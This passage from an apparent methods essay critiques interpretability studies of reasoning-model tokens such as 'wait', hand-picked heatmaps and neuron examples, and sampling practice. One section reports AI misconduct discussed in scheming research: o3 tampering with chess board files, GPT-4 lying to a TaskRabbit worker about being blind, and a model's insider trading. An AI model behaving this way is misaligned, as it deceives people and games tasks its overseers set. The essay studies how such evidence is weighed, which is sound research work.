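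None of these experiments tests the word list, because they select positions by entropy and ignore which word appears there. They would include an uncertain digit but leave out a "wait" that the model was sure to write, and many occurrences of "wait" could be left out this way. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, examined the 100 responses in which a small reasoning model used "wait" most, and found that the model gave the word an average probability of 0.88. If the remaining 0.12 went to a single alternative, the entropy would be 0.37. If ten alternatives shared it equally, the entropy would be 0.64, still below Wang, Yu and colleagues' threshold. Responses full of "wait" are unusual, and this was a different model, but they show that a word can rank first in the word cloud and still often appear where entropy is low.

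A researcher could test whether the words themselves matter by training on every occurrence of the 100 words in the word cloud, then comparing the result with training on other words at positions where the model is equally uncertain.

### Blocking the words at information peaks

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, did intervene on words. They first estimated the mutual information between each model's internal state at every step of its working and its state when given the correct answer, using a measure of statistical dependence called HSIC. A step counted as a peak if its value was more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the third quartile for that response, a standard cutoff for outliers. They then charted the 30 tokens that appeared most often at peaks.

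These raw counts aren't adjusted for how often each token occurs, so they favour common tokens. The charts include "The", "the" and "and" as well as "So", "Hmm" and "Wait". Some of the counts must also be small. One 7B model averaged 2.6 peaks per problem, or about 260 over the 100 problems sampled, which is fewer than nine on average for each of 30 tokens. The average length was between 490 and 512 steps for all six models, which suggests that the analysis stopped at 512. If so, the charts mostly describe the start of the working, which may be why "Okay", "First" and "Let" appear.

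Qian and colleagues also prove a limit on the probability of a wrong answer, pₑ:

pₑ ≤ ½[H(y) − Σ I(y; hₜ | h₍<ₜ₎)]

H(y) is the initial uncertainty about the answer y, and each term in the sum is the information about y that step t adds beyond all the earlier steps. A peak, however, measures how closely one step on its own relates to the answer. A peak that repeats information from earlier steps would add nothing to the sum, so the proof doesn't show that peaks reduce errors.

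Qian and colleagues' intervention is better evidence. They set the probability of some of the peak tokens to zero, so the model could not write them, and its accuracy on mathematics problems fell considerably. Blocking the same number of other tokens, chosen at random, had little or no effect. They conclude that the peak tokens are crucial to reasoning.

That conclusion depends on how common the other tokens were, which neither the paper nor its appendices state. Suppose the researchers drew them from a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, of which the model uses 2,000 in its mathematics answers. Ten random tokens would then have an 85 per cent chance of including none of those 2,000. The experiments used a temperature of 0, at which the model always picks the most likely token, so blocking tokens it would never have picked leaves every answer the same, and the control could hardly have lowered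 accuracy.

Drawing the control tokens from the models' own answers would improve the comparison, but most of those tokens would still be much rarer than "So" or "Let". Masud and Parvez's random mask had a milder version of this problem.

Qian and colleagues also passed the model's internal state through one layer twice whenever it wrote a peak token. This raised one model's AIME 2024 accuracy by a relative 20 per cent. They compared the result only with the unmodified model, so we don't know whether doing the same at other common words would have helped as much.

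### Doing without "wait"

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*. They started from the most frequent words in 32 runs of the model QwQ-32B on AIME 2025. Their description mentions 15 words, but the printed list has 17, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "check", "now" and "any". They presumably used some judgement as well as frequency, because the list doesn't include "the" or "so".

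They then blocked every vocabulary entry that contained one of these words, except accidental matches such as "Ohio" for "oh". Blocking all the variants prevents the substitution seen in Qian and colleagues' experiment, where models that couldn't write "Wait" sometimes wrote "But wait" instead. The table shows accuracy before and after blocking.

| Model | AMC 2023 (easier) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Change in length |
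|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3 → 95.5 | 73.3 → 71.3 | 66.7 → 68.0 | −16% to −31% |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus | 90.0 → 96.0 | 70.0 → 69.3 | 59.3 → 62.7 | −23% to −29% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7 | 81.3 → 83.3 | 66.7 → 64.4 | −13% to −16% |

With 30 problems and five runs, two points on AIME is three answers out of 150. These results rule out a collapse in accuracy, but not a loss of a few points. Accuracy did fall on some other tasks. On EMMA-mini, a test of reasoning about images, the accuracy of the model Kimi-VL fell from 34.8 to 27.5 per cent as its answers became 60 per cent shorter.

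Blocking the words also didn't stop the models from checking their work. In one example, Qwen3-32B still checked its solution twice, whereas its normal answer worked through essentially the same algebra five times. The experiment therefore tests only whether models need the words, not whether they need to reflect.

Ding and colleagues tested a much smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and blocked "wait", "hmm", "hold on", "alternatively", "maybe", "however", "but" and "okay". They report that average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 43.9 to 44.0 per cent while answers became 31 per cent shorter. But the simple average of the six scores they list fell from 41.5 to 40.9. Accuracy dropped by 1.5 to 1.7 points on four benchmarks and rose by 0.8 and 1.8 points on the other two.

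A length limit probably hid some of the harm. The model had to finish within 8,192 tokens, and its normal answers on AIME 2024 averaged 7,410, so many must have reached the limit. Blocking the words helped the model finish. Ding and colleagues report that failures from excessive reflection or unfinished answers fell from 86 to 37 per cent. If these are shares of all failures, other kinds of failure rose from 14 to 63 per cent. Since the total number of failures barely changed, the model must have made many more mistakes of other kinds. With a higher limit, blocking the words might have clearly lowered accuracy.

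They also found that wrong answers contained twice as many of these words as correct ones. This is weak evidence that the words cause errors, because hard problems lead to both more errors and more attempts to check.

### Where "wait" appears

Averaging over every "wait" may hide differences between its uses. Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, cut off models' reasoning at many points, asked for an answer each time and recorded the probability of the correct one. In successful answers, this probability usually jumped at some point. They call a "wait" before the jump "rethink" and one after it "recall", because the later ones are mostly followed by a check of an answer the model has already found.

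R1-32B and s1.1-32B are built on the same base model, but R1-32B was trained on about 800,000 examples of reasoning and s1.1-32B on about 1,000. In correct answers, s1.1-32B had about 1.5 times as many "rethink" uses of "wait", but R1-32B's were about four times as likely to come shortly before the probability of the correct answer rose by more than 80 percentage points. The small training set may have taught s1.1-32B to write "wait" without teaching it when a change of approach would help.

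The comparison between models is informative, but the position of a "rethink" wait isn't evidence that it caused the jump. Every such "wait" comes before the jump by definition, as do common words like "so" and "the" in the same stretch of text. A better test would compare how often a jump follows "wait" with how often it follows other words that start a paragraph at a similar stage. Hwang and colleagues say their analyses are correlational.

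They also blocked words, using a better control than random tokens. For each model, they found which words were more likely to start a paragraph in correct answers and which were more likely to start one in wrong answers. For R1-32B, the correct-answer words were "I", "Therefore", "The", "Let" and "First", and the wrong-answer words were "Wait", "Alternatively", "But", "In" and "If". The table shows average accuracy on three benchmarks.

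| Words blocked | R1-32B | QwQ-32B | s1.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 74.7% | 70.2% |
| Linked to correct answers | 80.2% | 73.2% | 74.9% |
| Linked to wrong answers | 77.3% | 70.1% | 71.2% |
| Both groups | 78.5% | 68.0% | 70.9% |

In R1-32B, blocking the "Wait" group lowered the score by 3.7 points, and blocking the "Therefore" group lowered it by 0.8. Each group contains five common words that start paragraphs, so this comparison is much fairer than one with random vocabulary entries. But the groups still differ in frequency. In wrong answers, the "Wait" group had a combined probability of 45 per cent at the start of a paragraph, compared with 8 per cent for the "Therefore" group, so blocking the "Wait" group interfered far more often, at least on problems that were hard for the model.

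The QwQ-32B result is harder to explain by reflection. Its second group ("This", "If", "In", "The" and "Alternatively") didn't include "Wait", but blocking the group still lowered the score by 4.6 points. Perhaps a model does worse whenever it can't start paragraphs in its usual way.

### A score that ranks content words first

In *Dynamic Thinking-Token Selection for Efficient Reasoning in Large Reasoning Models*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) wanted to save memory by discarding unimportant parts of a model's working. They scored each token by the total attention it received from the final answer's tokens. Content words made up a much larger share of the high-scoring tokens than of the low-scoring ones.

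To test the scores, they gave models the question and only the top-scoring 30 per cent of the working, then asked for the answer. Accuracy was close to that with the full working, and much higher than with random or low-scoring tokens. The comparison is reasonably well controlled because the selections were the same length, but the high-scoring tokens may include the solution itself, which the model often writes near the end of its working.

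This ranking seems to contradict the lists of connectives because it measures something different. Guo, Chen and colleagues tested which tokens a model needs to write an answer once the working is complete. "Wait" could lead a model to find its mistake and then be useless once the working includes the corrected result. The study also counted all adverbs as content words, including "however" and "therefore", so its ranking differs less from the lists than it appears to.

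### Why do the results conflict?

The word lists explain some of the conflict. Qian and colleagues print 15 peak tokens that they used in another experiment, and only five of them ("Hmm", "Wait", "But", "Now" and "Maybe") are on Wang, Feng and colleagues' list. The other ten include "So", "Let", "I", "If" and "Therefore". If the tokens Qian and colleagues blocked were similar to these 15, both results could be correct, because blocking them made it hard for models to state a step or draw a conclusion, while Wang, Feng and colleagues mainly made backtracking less likely.

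The studies also used different models. Most of Qian and colleagues' models were distilled, meaning they learned by imitating a stronger model's written reasoning. Wang, Feng and colleagues found that blocking the words they tested lowered distilled Qwen3 models' scores by more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025, while the scores of Qwen3-32B, trained by reinforcement learning, did not drop much. They suggest that distilled models depend more on the wording they copied. But the distilled models had only 4 to 14 billion parameters, so their smaller size could also explain the larger drop.

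Problem difficulty and length limits also affect the results. On easy problems, the model makes few errors for a second look to correct, and under a tight length limit, any change that shortens answers has an advantage. Ding and colleagues' distilled model appears to be an exception to the pattern in distilled models, but its 8,192-token limit may explain the difference.

On this evidence, large models trained by reinforcement learning can probably solve contest problems nearly as well without "wait" and similar words. The claim that high-scoring words matter more than other equally common words has much weaker support, because no experiment described here closely matched the two sets of words.

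### Matching the controls

A fair control has to disturb the model as much as the main intervention does. Blocking equal numbers of vocabulary entries doesn't ensure this, but a researcher can calculate the size of the disturbance. If the blocked token had probability p, the model divides every other token's probability by 1 − p. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, is then

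disturbance = −ln(1 − p)

Blocking a token with a probability of 0.88 gives 2.12, while blocking one with a probability of 0.30 gives 0.36. Adding up the disturbance over all positions in a typical response accounts for both how often a word would appear and how strongly the model expects it. Here are three invented sets of blocked words:

| Blocked words | Positions per response | Probability at each | Total disturbance |
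|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" and its variants | 40 | 0.88 | 85 |
| Other common openings | 40 | 0.30 | 14 |
| One random vocabulary entry | 10,000 | 0.0000001 | 0.001 |

Even the common openings, which appear as often as "wait", disturb the model only a sixth as much. If no other words come close to the total disturbance from "wait", the researcher can instead block "wait" at a random sixth of its positions.

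The control words should also appear in similar places, because a word that opens a paragraph can redirect everything after it, and a word in the middle of an equation has a different role. "Wait" is therefore best compared with words such as "so" and "now". It also matters when the word is blocked, since blocking it after the model has found the answer may only shorten the text.

One control list isn't enough, because it might happen to contain an especially important or unimportant word. With 20 or more matched lists, a researcher can calculate a p-value as in the test with randomised networks, by counting how many of them reduce accuracy at least as much as the real list does.

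It also helps to vary the size of the penalty on a token. Lowering the token's logit by 1 reduces a probability of 0.50 to 0.27, and lowering it by 2 reduces the probability to 0.12. If the token matters, accuracy should usually fall further as the penalty grows. An effect that appears only under a complete ban may come from forcing the model into odd phrasing.

Each condition needs many sampled answers per problem, with confidence intervals computed by resampling whole problems. Training experiments need several runs with different random seeds. A paper should also report accuracy at more than one length limit and count unfinished answers separately from wrong ones.

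### When a change makes the text unnatural

Deleting tokens from existing text can also produce text unlike most of what a model saw in training. For example, removing "dog" from "Can you stop the dog from" leaves "Can you stop the from". Any change in the output then reflects both the loss of "dog" and the broken grammar. This affects both deletion scores and the deletion tests researchers use to compare rankings. Deleting matched words from the same texts gives a baseline for the damage if those deletions leave equally awkward gaps.

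*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* examines a softer test, which keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution score and otherwise replaces its embedding with zeros. An attribution method that gives higher scores overall keeps more of the text, so it can seem better at finding the tokens a model needs. The paper corrects this by raising each method's scores to a power that makes the expected share of retained tokens equal across methods. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.09 keep 45 per cent of tokens on average, while their square roots, 0.9 and 0.3, keep 60 per cent. This makes the comparison fairer, but an embedding of zeros is still an unnatural input.

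Resampling avoids the problem for text that a model writes itself, because every continuation is text the model could have written normally. The post *token level forking paths in reasoning traces some examples* describes cutting off a model's reasoning at each token in turn, letting the model continue 20 times and recording how often it succeeds. The post gives an uncertainty of about 15 percentage points either way, but at a success rate of 50 per cent, a 95 per cent interval would be about 22 points either way. Narrowing it to 5 points either way would take nearly 400 continuations per token.

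Researchers could use the same method to measure how "wait" affects the success rate. At a point where the model might write it, they would generate 200 continuations that start with "Wait" and 200 that start with the likeliest alternative. The difference in success rates would be accurate to about 10 percentage points at one position. The average difference over 100 positions from different problems would be accurate to about 1 point for that set of positions. For the result to apply to "wait" in general, the positions should be a random sample, unlike the post's examples, which its author chose by hand because they looked interesting.

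## How do hand-picked examples mislead?

A large corpus contains a few good examples of almost any pattern, including rare and accidental ones. The texts researchers quote beside a ranking are often the most persuasive part of a paper, but readers can't learn much from them without knowing how the researchers searched and how many texts they searched.

### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose a researcher has 2,000 transcripts of a model's reasoning and wants to show that the model expresses doubt before it corrects a mistake. If this happens in only 1 per cent of the transcripts, the researcher still has 20 to quote, and few papers have room for more than three. The table compares three transcripts the researcher picked with three drawn at random.

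| How common the pattern is | Expected cases in 2,000 | Chance that at least three exist to pick | Chance that three random transcripts all show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 32% | 1 in a billion |
| 1% | 20 | almost 100% | 1 in a million |
| 10% | 200 | almost 100% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1,000 | almost 100% | 1 in 8 |

Three good examples of a pattern almost certainly exist whether it occurs in 1 per cent of transcripts or in half of them, so readers can't tell from hand-picked examples which rate is right. Finding the pattern in all of three randomly chosen transcripts would be 125,000 times as likely if the rate were 50 per cent as if it were 1 per cent.

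Random scores can also produce good examples. A heatmap shows a text with each token shaded by its attribution score. Suppose each film review in a collection has 20 tokens, and 2 of them, such as "dull" and "awful", would look sensible as the top-scoring token. Random scores would rank one of those two first in 10 per cent of reviews, so 200 reviews would produce about 20 convincing heatmaps.

A looser standard yields more examples. If the researcher accepts a sensible token anywhere in the top three, about 57 of the 200 heatmaps qualify. If they require a sensible token in first place but try five attribution methods on each review and keep the best result, about 82 reviews qualify, provided the methods' errors are independent. Requiring both sensible tokens to take the top two places yields far fewer, about one review in 190.

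The heatmaps become evidence once the researcher counts how many of the 200 put a sensible token first. If 60 do, that is more than nine standard deviations above the 20 expected from random scores. The three heatmaps printed in the paper could look the same whether the count was 60 or 20.

### Choosing the best cases

Picking successes seems to be normal practice in genomics, where researchers apply the same attribution methods to models that process DNA sequences. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to extract information from 3,575 papers published between 2010 and 2025. In 86 per cent of them, the researchers used a single interpretation method. Nearly half relied on judging by eye whether the output made sense, and only 2.81 per cent checked it with laboratory experiments. Most papers reported one to three cases in which the method agreed with known biology,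 typically without saying whether the researchers had examined others.

One author checked 100 papers by hand and agreed with 98 per cent of the extracted information. But the search terms included "attention mechanism", so some of the papers may have used attention only as a model component, without trying to explain anything.

Biologists have located many of the short stretches of DNA where particular proteins bind, so they can check an attribution method against known answers. Zhou and colleagues trained three models to predict whether each of five proteins would bind to a piece of DNA, and scored every position with five attribution methods. For each piece with a known binding site, they found the window of the site's length with the highest total score and measured the fraction of the site it covered.

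One model's results depended heavily on the protein. The median overlap was above 0.5 for every method with CTCF, which has a long and distinctive site. It was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 with GATA1 and with MAX, which the researchers had also chosen as an easy case. With SP1 and TBP, every method gave an overlap close to zero for the vast majority of sequences.

Good pictures were still easy to find. Zhou and colleagues show one in which the scores peak exactly on the known site and another in which the high scores all fall elsewhere. They report that failures were far more common than successes for most of the proteins. Chance alone could produce many good pictures. Their data include 1,808 SP1 sequences with a known site. If each sequence had 1,000 positions and each site had 10, a 10-position window placed at random would cover at least half of the site about 1.1 per cent of the time,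 which would give about 20 good pictures.

Using several methods gives researchers more pictures to choose from. The average rank correlation between any two of the five methods was at most 0.37, so someone who dislikes one picture has a good chance of getting a very different one from another method.

Attribution scores may be accurate even when the high ones overlap poorly with the binding site. SP1 binds in regions rich in the DNA letters G and C, so a model could predict binding from the general mix of letters without locating the site. In that case, a picture of the scores peaking on the site would mislead a biologist about how the model usually makes its predictions.

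### Showing only the highest-scoring cases

A researcher can avoid hand-picking examples by always printing the ten with the highest scores, but those ten may be unlike the rest. Suppose "dog" occurs 1,000 times. In 10 of those it is part of "hot dog" and scores 3, and in the other 990 it scores 0.1. The average is 0.129. All ten printed examples show "hot dog", although they contribute only 23 per cent of the total score.

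The top examples also depend on which texts the researcher searched. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied individual neurons in BERT. Each neuron was one of the 768 numbers in the final layer's summary of a sentence. They ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through the model and read the ones that activated a neuron most.

Neuron 221 in the same model had different top sentences in different datasets. In a set of questions posted on Quora, the top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". Anyone who saw only these might have called it a song-title neuron. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described events and began with a date, such as "On 15 September 1940". In a collection of online novels, they described characters taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

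To see how general this was, the researchers had two annotators look at each set of ten sentences and record any pattern they noticed. The annotators knew which dataset each set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-scoring or random. Some top-scoring sets came from single neurons and others from random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of all 768 neurons.

| Ten sentences shown | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
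|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Highest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Chosen at random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The top sentences did have more in common than random ones. But arbitrary mixtures of neurons produced patterns as often as single neurons did, so finding a pattern is not evidence that a neuron has a special role. The samples were small enough that a true difference of up to about 20 percentage points between single neurons and mixtures could have gone unnoticed.

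Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets. The table's 25 sets come from all four datasets, so this average may be based on far fewer than 25 neurons. The main finding doesn't depend on the exact figure, since even one neuron with three convincing meanings shows that a reader can't rely on a single dataset.

The cause is partly geometric. BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to be close together and share a topic or style. The four datasets also occupy mostly separate regions, so each has different sentences at its edge. Some sentences are so far out that they are top examples for many neurons. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most distant 1 per cent of Quora questions filled 48 per cent of all the top-ten places. Outliers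 don't fully explain the patterns, though, because they persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 10 per cent.

Some patterns beyond the top ten did hold across datasets. For each neuron, the researchers sorted each dataset's sentences into five levels of activation and checked whether the frequency of each of 915 common tokens rose or fell steadily from level to level. In about 1.6 per cent of neuron-token pairs, the token's frequency moved steadily in the same direction in all four datasets. If the datasets were independent, chance alone would produce this in about one pair in 100 million. The tokens involved most often were words such as "can", "is" and "was", which would have been hard to guess from the sentences about songs and pockets.

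BERT is an old model, and a neuron's activation isn't an attribution score. But similar texts tend to get similar scores under many methods, so a token's highest-scoring examples can share a topic that has nothing to do with why the token's average attribution is high.

### Filtering the list before display

A third way to select examples is to remove part of a ranking before readers see it. Two studies of reasoning models did this with high-entropy tokens, which appear where a model is very uncertain about what to write next.

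Guan, Li and colleagues analysed 45.9 million tokens written by three models in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026). They took the 20% of tokens that contributed most to average entropy and made a word cloud of the most frequent ones, keeping only complete English words. From this, they concluded that high-entropy tokens are mainly "transition tokens", such as "wait" and "but".

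The word cloud can't show that high-entropy tokens are "mainly" transition words, because the filter removed every digit, symbol and word fragment, and mathematical reasoning is full of them. Suppose 1,000 high-entropy occurrences consist of 600 symbols and digits, 200 fragments, 120 ordinary words and 80 transition words. Transition words make up 8 per cent of the full set but 40 per cent of the complete words. Their share may look even larger in a word cloud of the most frequent words, because a few transition words recur often while the ordinary words are more varied.

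Guan and colleagues stop a model's reasoning when its recent average entropy rises too far above its average so far. They explain the method by treating average entropy as a rough count of transition words. If most of the entropy comes from numbers and symbols instead, the method may still save time, but for another reason. Counting the transition words in the stretches that trigger a stop would help settle whether their explanation is right.

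Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *ARES*, filtered more heavily, using a GPT model to label each candidate token as relevant to reasoning or not and keeping a fixed vocabulary of the relevant ones. Their word cloud of the remaining high-entropy tokens includes "explain", "assume", "constraint" and "conclude", and the caption describes these as reasoning triggers that highlight the "interpretable basis" of their training reward. But every word in the cloud had already been selected for relevance to reasoning, so the cloud would have looked like this even if high-entropy tokens had no special connection with reasoning.

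In the paper's text, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the entropy of single tokens is noisy, that punctuation and function words often dominate it, and that words such as "but" and "however" can have very low entropy. They therefore average entropy over several consecutive tokens. They also define the number of high-entropy tokens in two ways. One appendix counts single tokens from the filtered vocabulary, while the printed training algorithm counts positions where the average entropy is high, whatever the word. If they ran the printed algorithm, the word cloud doesn't describe what the reward counted.

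Filtering is often sensible, since a word cloud of brackets and digits wouldn't be useful. A researcher can make a filtered list informative by reporting how much the filter removed and applying the same filter to a comparison set. For example, transition words would be linked to high entropy if they made up 40 per cent of the complete words at high entropy and 5 per cent at low entropy. If they made up 40 per cent of both, the word cloud would show only which words the models use most.

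### Changing the hypothesis to fit the examples

People can also keep the same examples and change the claim to fit them. Someone might expect a token's top examples to be about medicine, find that they are mostly questions, and decide that the token is about questions. The examples fit the new claim because the person based it on them.

People can easily find patterns in random sentences. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' study, at least one of the two annotators found a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets. A pattern had to fit only three of the ten sentences in a set. Patterns recorded across the whole study included "Indian jobs", "flirtation" and "long blocks of text".

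Chance patterns are common under a rule this loose. If 10 per cent of sentences have some property, such as mentioning a war, at least three out of ten random sentences will share it about 7 per cent of the time. If an annotator would notice any of 20 independent properties, each equally common, the chance of finding at least one pattern rises to 77 per cent.

The annotators also differed widely in how many patterns they found. One found 40 patterns in 25 sets, and another found 23 patterns in 40 sets. They didn't all look at the same sets, which may explain some of the gap, but Bolukbasi and colleagues suspect that some patterns came from an annotator's "(overactive) imagination".

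A vague category has the same effect as a changed hypothesis. In a study of models that cheat at chess by tampering with the game's files, the definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, object that such a move may just be a bad one. They accept the main finding for OpenAI's model o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of games, because rewriting the board is clearly different from playing badly.

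### Stories about apes and scheming models

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on AI "scheming" with earlier attempts to teach language to apes. Researchers use "scheming" to mean covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developers don't want. The comparison is useful because both fields relied on striking stories, and for the ape research we know what happened when someone examined the full record.

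In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs. When Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". She may have invented a name for it, as many people believed, or she may have signed "water" and then "bird" because both were in view, or the pair may have been luck. If one random pair of signs in 500 would suit whatever is in front of a chimpanzee, 5,000 random pairs would produce about ten impressive examples.

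The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who was raising a chimpanzee called Nim, hoped to confirm the earlier results. He recorded every interaction between Nim and the trainers and analysed the signs statistically. The recordings showed that the trainers were unknowingly prompting Nim with the right signs. Nim's signing also lacked the structure of language, and one "sentence" of 16 signs just repeated a request for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published these results in 1979.

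The best-known story about a scheming model comes from OpenAI's report on GPT-4. The model pretended to be blind while trying to get a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs website, to solve a test designed to keep out bots. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher, not the model, suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing. The prompts and transcript weren't public, so outsiders couldn't tell how much encouragement the model had needed to lie.

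Careful authors often warn readers about such limits, but other people leave out the warnings when they repeat the story. They can also get the numbers wrong. For example, Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which models received hints about the right answer. They say in one place that the models' reasoning mentioned the hint in 20 to 30 per cent of cases, and in another that it failed to mention the hint in 20 to 30 per cent.

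Their paper has a similar weakness to the work it criticises. They claim that many scheming studies lack proper controls, but they discuss selected studies without counting how many have the fault. They do say that the criticisms don't apply to every paper, and they praise one by Anthropic for its strong control condition and others for careful statistics or definitions. Zhou and colleagues' survey of genomics is stronger evidence about a field's habits because it includes a count.

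Summerfield and colleagues argue that a single event might be a fluke, in answer to the objection that one example can be enough when the worst case is what matters. A tennis player who wrongly calls a serve out may be cheating or mistaken, and we can tell which only from a repeated pattern.

I think both sides are right about different claims. If a developer claims that a model never deceives users, one verified transcript of deception refutes it, however long the search took. Even a rare failure can matter. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 conversations, it would occur 100 times a day in a service with a million daily conversations. But the transcript doesn't show whether the rate is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10, or whether the model would behave the same way without the researcher's prompt. Summerfield and colleagues quote a study of insider trading by a model. The study presents its single example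 as an "existence proof" and draws no conclusion about how likely the behaviour is in practice.

### What readers add

Even a fairly chosen heatmap can mislead, because people don't read the shading accurately. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed people texts with words shaded by importance and asked how important particular words had been to the model. Although the shading gave the answer, irrelevant properties such as a word's length still affected the ratings. Using bar charts or adjusting the shading to compensate reduced some of these distortions.

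In a follow-up, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023), the same group found that a word's rating was also affected by the shading of the words next to it. The effect depended on which side the neighbour was on and whether the two words formed a phrase. A reader might therefore judge "good" in "very good" differently depending on how dark "very" is, even if the score for "good" hasn't changed.

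Word clouds probably add a similar distortion. At the same font size, "however" is about three and a half times as wide as "so", which may lead a reader to think "however" scored higher.

Readers also tend to trust explanations that match what they would have looked for themselves. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes this problem with saliency maps, which are heatmaps for images. Many saliency methods highlight edges, which people also find important, so the maps look reasonable whether or not they reflect the model. In one study the paper cites, seeing such maps didn't help people predict a model's answers to questions about images. In another, it helped only slightly.

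### The case for looking closely at examples

Although hand-picked examples can mislead, Olah and Jermyn argue in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* against dropping them and reporting only numbers. They think interpretability is a young field in which people don't yet know what to measure, so careful observation should count as a result in its own right.

Part of their argument is that a summary number hides most of the data. They use Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that have the same means, standard deviations and correlation but look very different on a graph. Average attribution has the same problem, since a token that scores 0.3 every time has the same average as one that scores 10 in 3 per cent of its occurrences and zero in the rest. The first has a small, steady effect, while the second might be a trigger that works only in certain phrases. Anyone who looked at the individual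 scores would see the difference.

Precise measurement doesn't help if the number doesn't track what the researcher cares about. Olah and Jermyn give an example from their team's work on dictionary learning, the technique behind sparse autoencoders. A change to the training method looked very promising based on summary statistics. The researchers realised that the statistics were misleading only when they looked at the features themselves.

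They also argue that a statistical test can only compare explanations someone has already thought of. A nineteenth-century physicist testing theories of why the Sun shines would have left out nuclear fusion, because nobody knew about nuclear physics. Reading examples can suggest explanations the researcher hadn't considered.

One answer to the charge of cherry-picking is that some observations show a "signal of structure", a pattern so detailed that it must come from the thing under study and not from noise or the instrument. Robert Hooke's seventeenth-century drawing of cells seen through a microscope was good evidence even if he had looked at hundreds of dull specimens first.

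The strength of a hand-picked example as evidence depends on how improbable the pattern is compared with the number of places someone looked for it. If noise had one chance in a billion of producing something like Hooke's cells, looking at 1,000 specimens would raise the chance only to about one in a million. But in the earlier heatmaps, random scores put a sensible word first in one review out of ten, so a researcher can expect to find a convincing heatmap after about ten tries.

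The structure must also come from the model. Olah and Jermyn warn that some saliency maps look detailed only because they copy the detail of the original image. Similarly, a highlighted sentence is meaningful because a person wrote it, and a list of sensible words may reflect the corpus or the tokenizer, which is why even an untrained network can produce one. By Olah and Jermyn's standard, most top-k lists and heatmaps aren't strong evidence about the model.

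Leavitt and Morcos call intuition essential and want researchers to use examples as a starting point for hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong. But they complain that researchers too often stop at the examples. They warn that picking examples by eye leads to cherry-picking, even when nobody intends it, and advise people to be more sceptical the more intuitive a picture feels.

That advice seems compatible with Olah and Jermyn's view that a striking pattern is a reason for confidence, because they mean patterns that nobody predicted. A word cloud of "wait", "however" and "assume" is persuasive because it contains just what a reader would expect from a model that reasons. Leavitt and Morcos's warning applies most strongly to that kind of example.

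Olah and Jermyn disagree with Leavitt and Morcos about what an observation can establish without an experiment. Olah and Jermyn hold that a sufficiently rich pattern can establish that something exists inside the model, even before anyone understands it. Leavitt and Morcos argue that showing something exists is a weak result, because it may not affect what the network does. They cite a well-known neuron that responded to the sentiment of a text. When other researchers disabled it, the network could still detect sentiment almost as well.

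Olah and Jermyn worry that researchers will measure the wrong thing very precisely, while Leavitt and Morcos worry that they will believe an attractive picture without measuring anything. Under a stricter standard, researchers would accept an explanation only once someone had used it to predict or change a model's behaviour. That suits claims about safety, where the purpose is to prevent failures, but scientists applying it would have dismissed Hooke's cells for a long time.

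I think Leavitt and Morcos have the better case on claims about average attribution, because a few striking occurrences can't establish how a token behaves across a corpus. Olah and Jermyn's argument is strongest earlier, when a researcher is deciding what to measure or checking whether a number means what it seems to mean.

Terrace studied Nim both by counting signs and by watching videos for long hours. Someone who had only counted might never have noticed the trainers' prompting. Unlike the story of Washoe and the swan, Terrace's recordings included everything, so he could also watch the dull and awkward moments.

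## How should examples be sampled and judged?

Unlike hand-picked examples, a random sample published in full can show roughly how often a pattern occurs. Twenty examples are enough for a first estimate, and two people can judge them in an afternoon. Most of the work is preparation, because the estimate means little if the researcher can change the claim, the sample or the judging after seeing the results.

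### What to write down first

Suppose a researcher studying bad medical advice notices that "completely" scores high in sentences such as "You can completely ignore chest pain". Before testing whether this pattern holds, they should define the population to sample from, which here is all 1,000 occurrences of "completely" in the training answers. The result will apply only to those occurrences.

Next, the researcher should write down the claim that most high-scoring occurrences of "completely" dismiss a health risk, and define its terms. "High-scoring" could mean the top tenth, and "dismisses a health risk" could mean that the sentence calls a symptom, drug or delay safe. The researcher should also write down what would count against the claim, such as fewer than half of the high-scoring occurrences fitting it, or low-scoring ones fitting it just as often.

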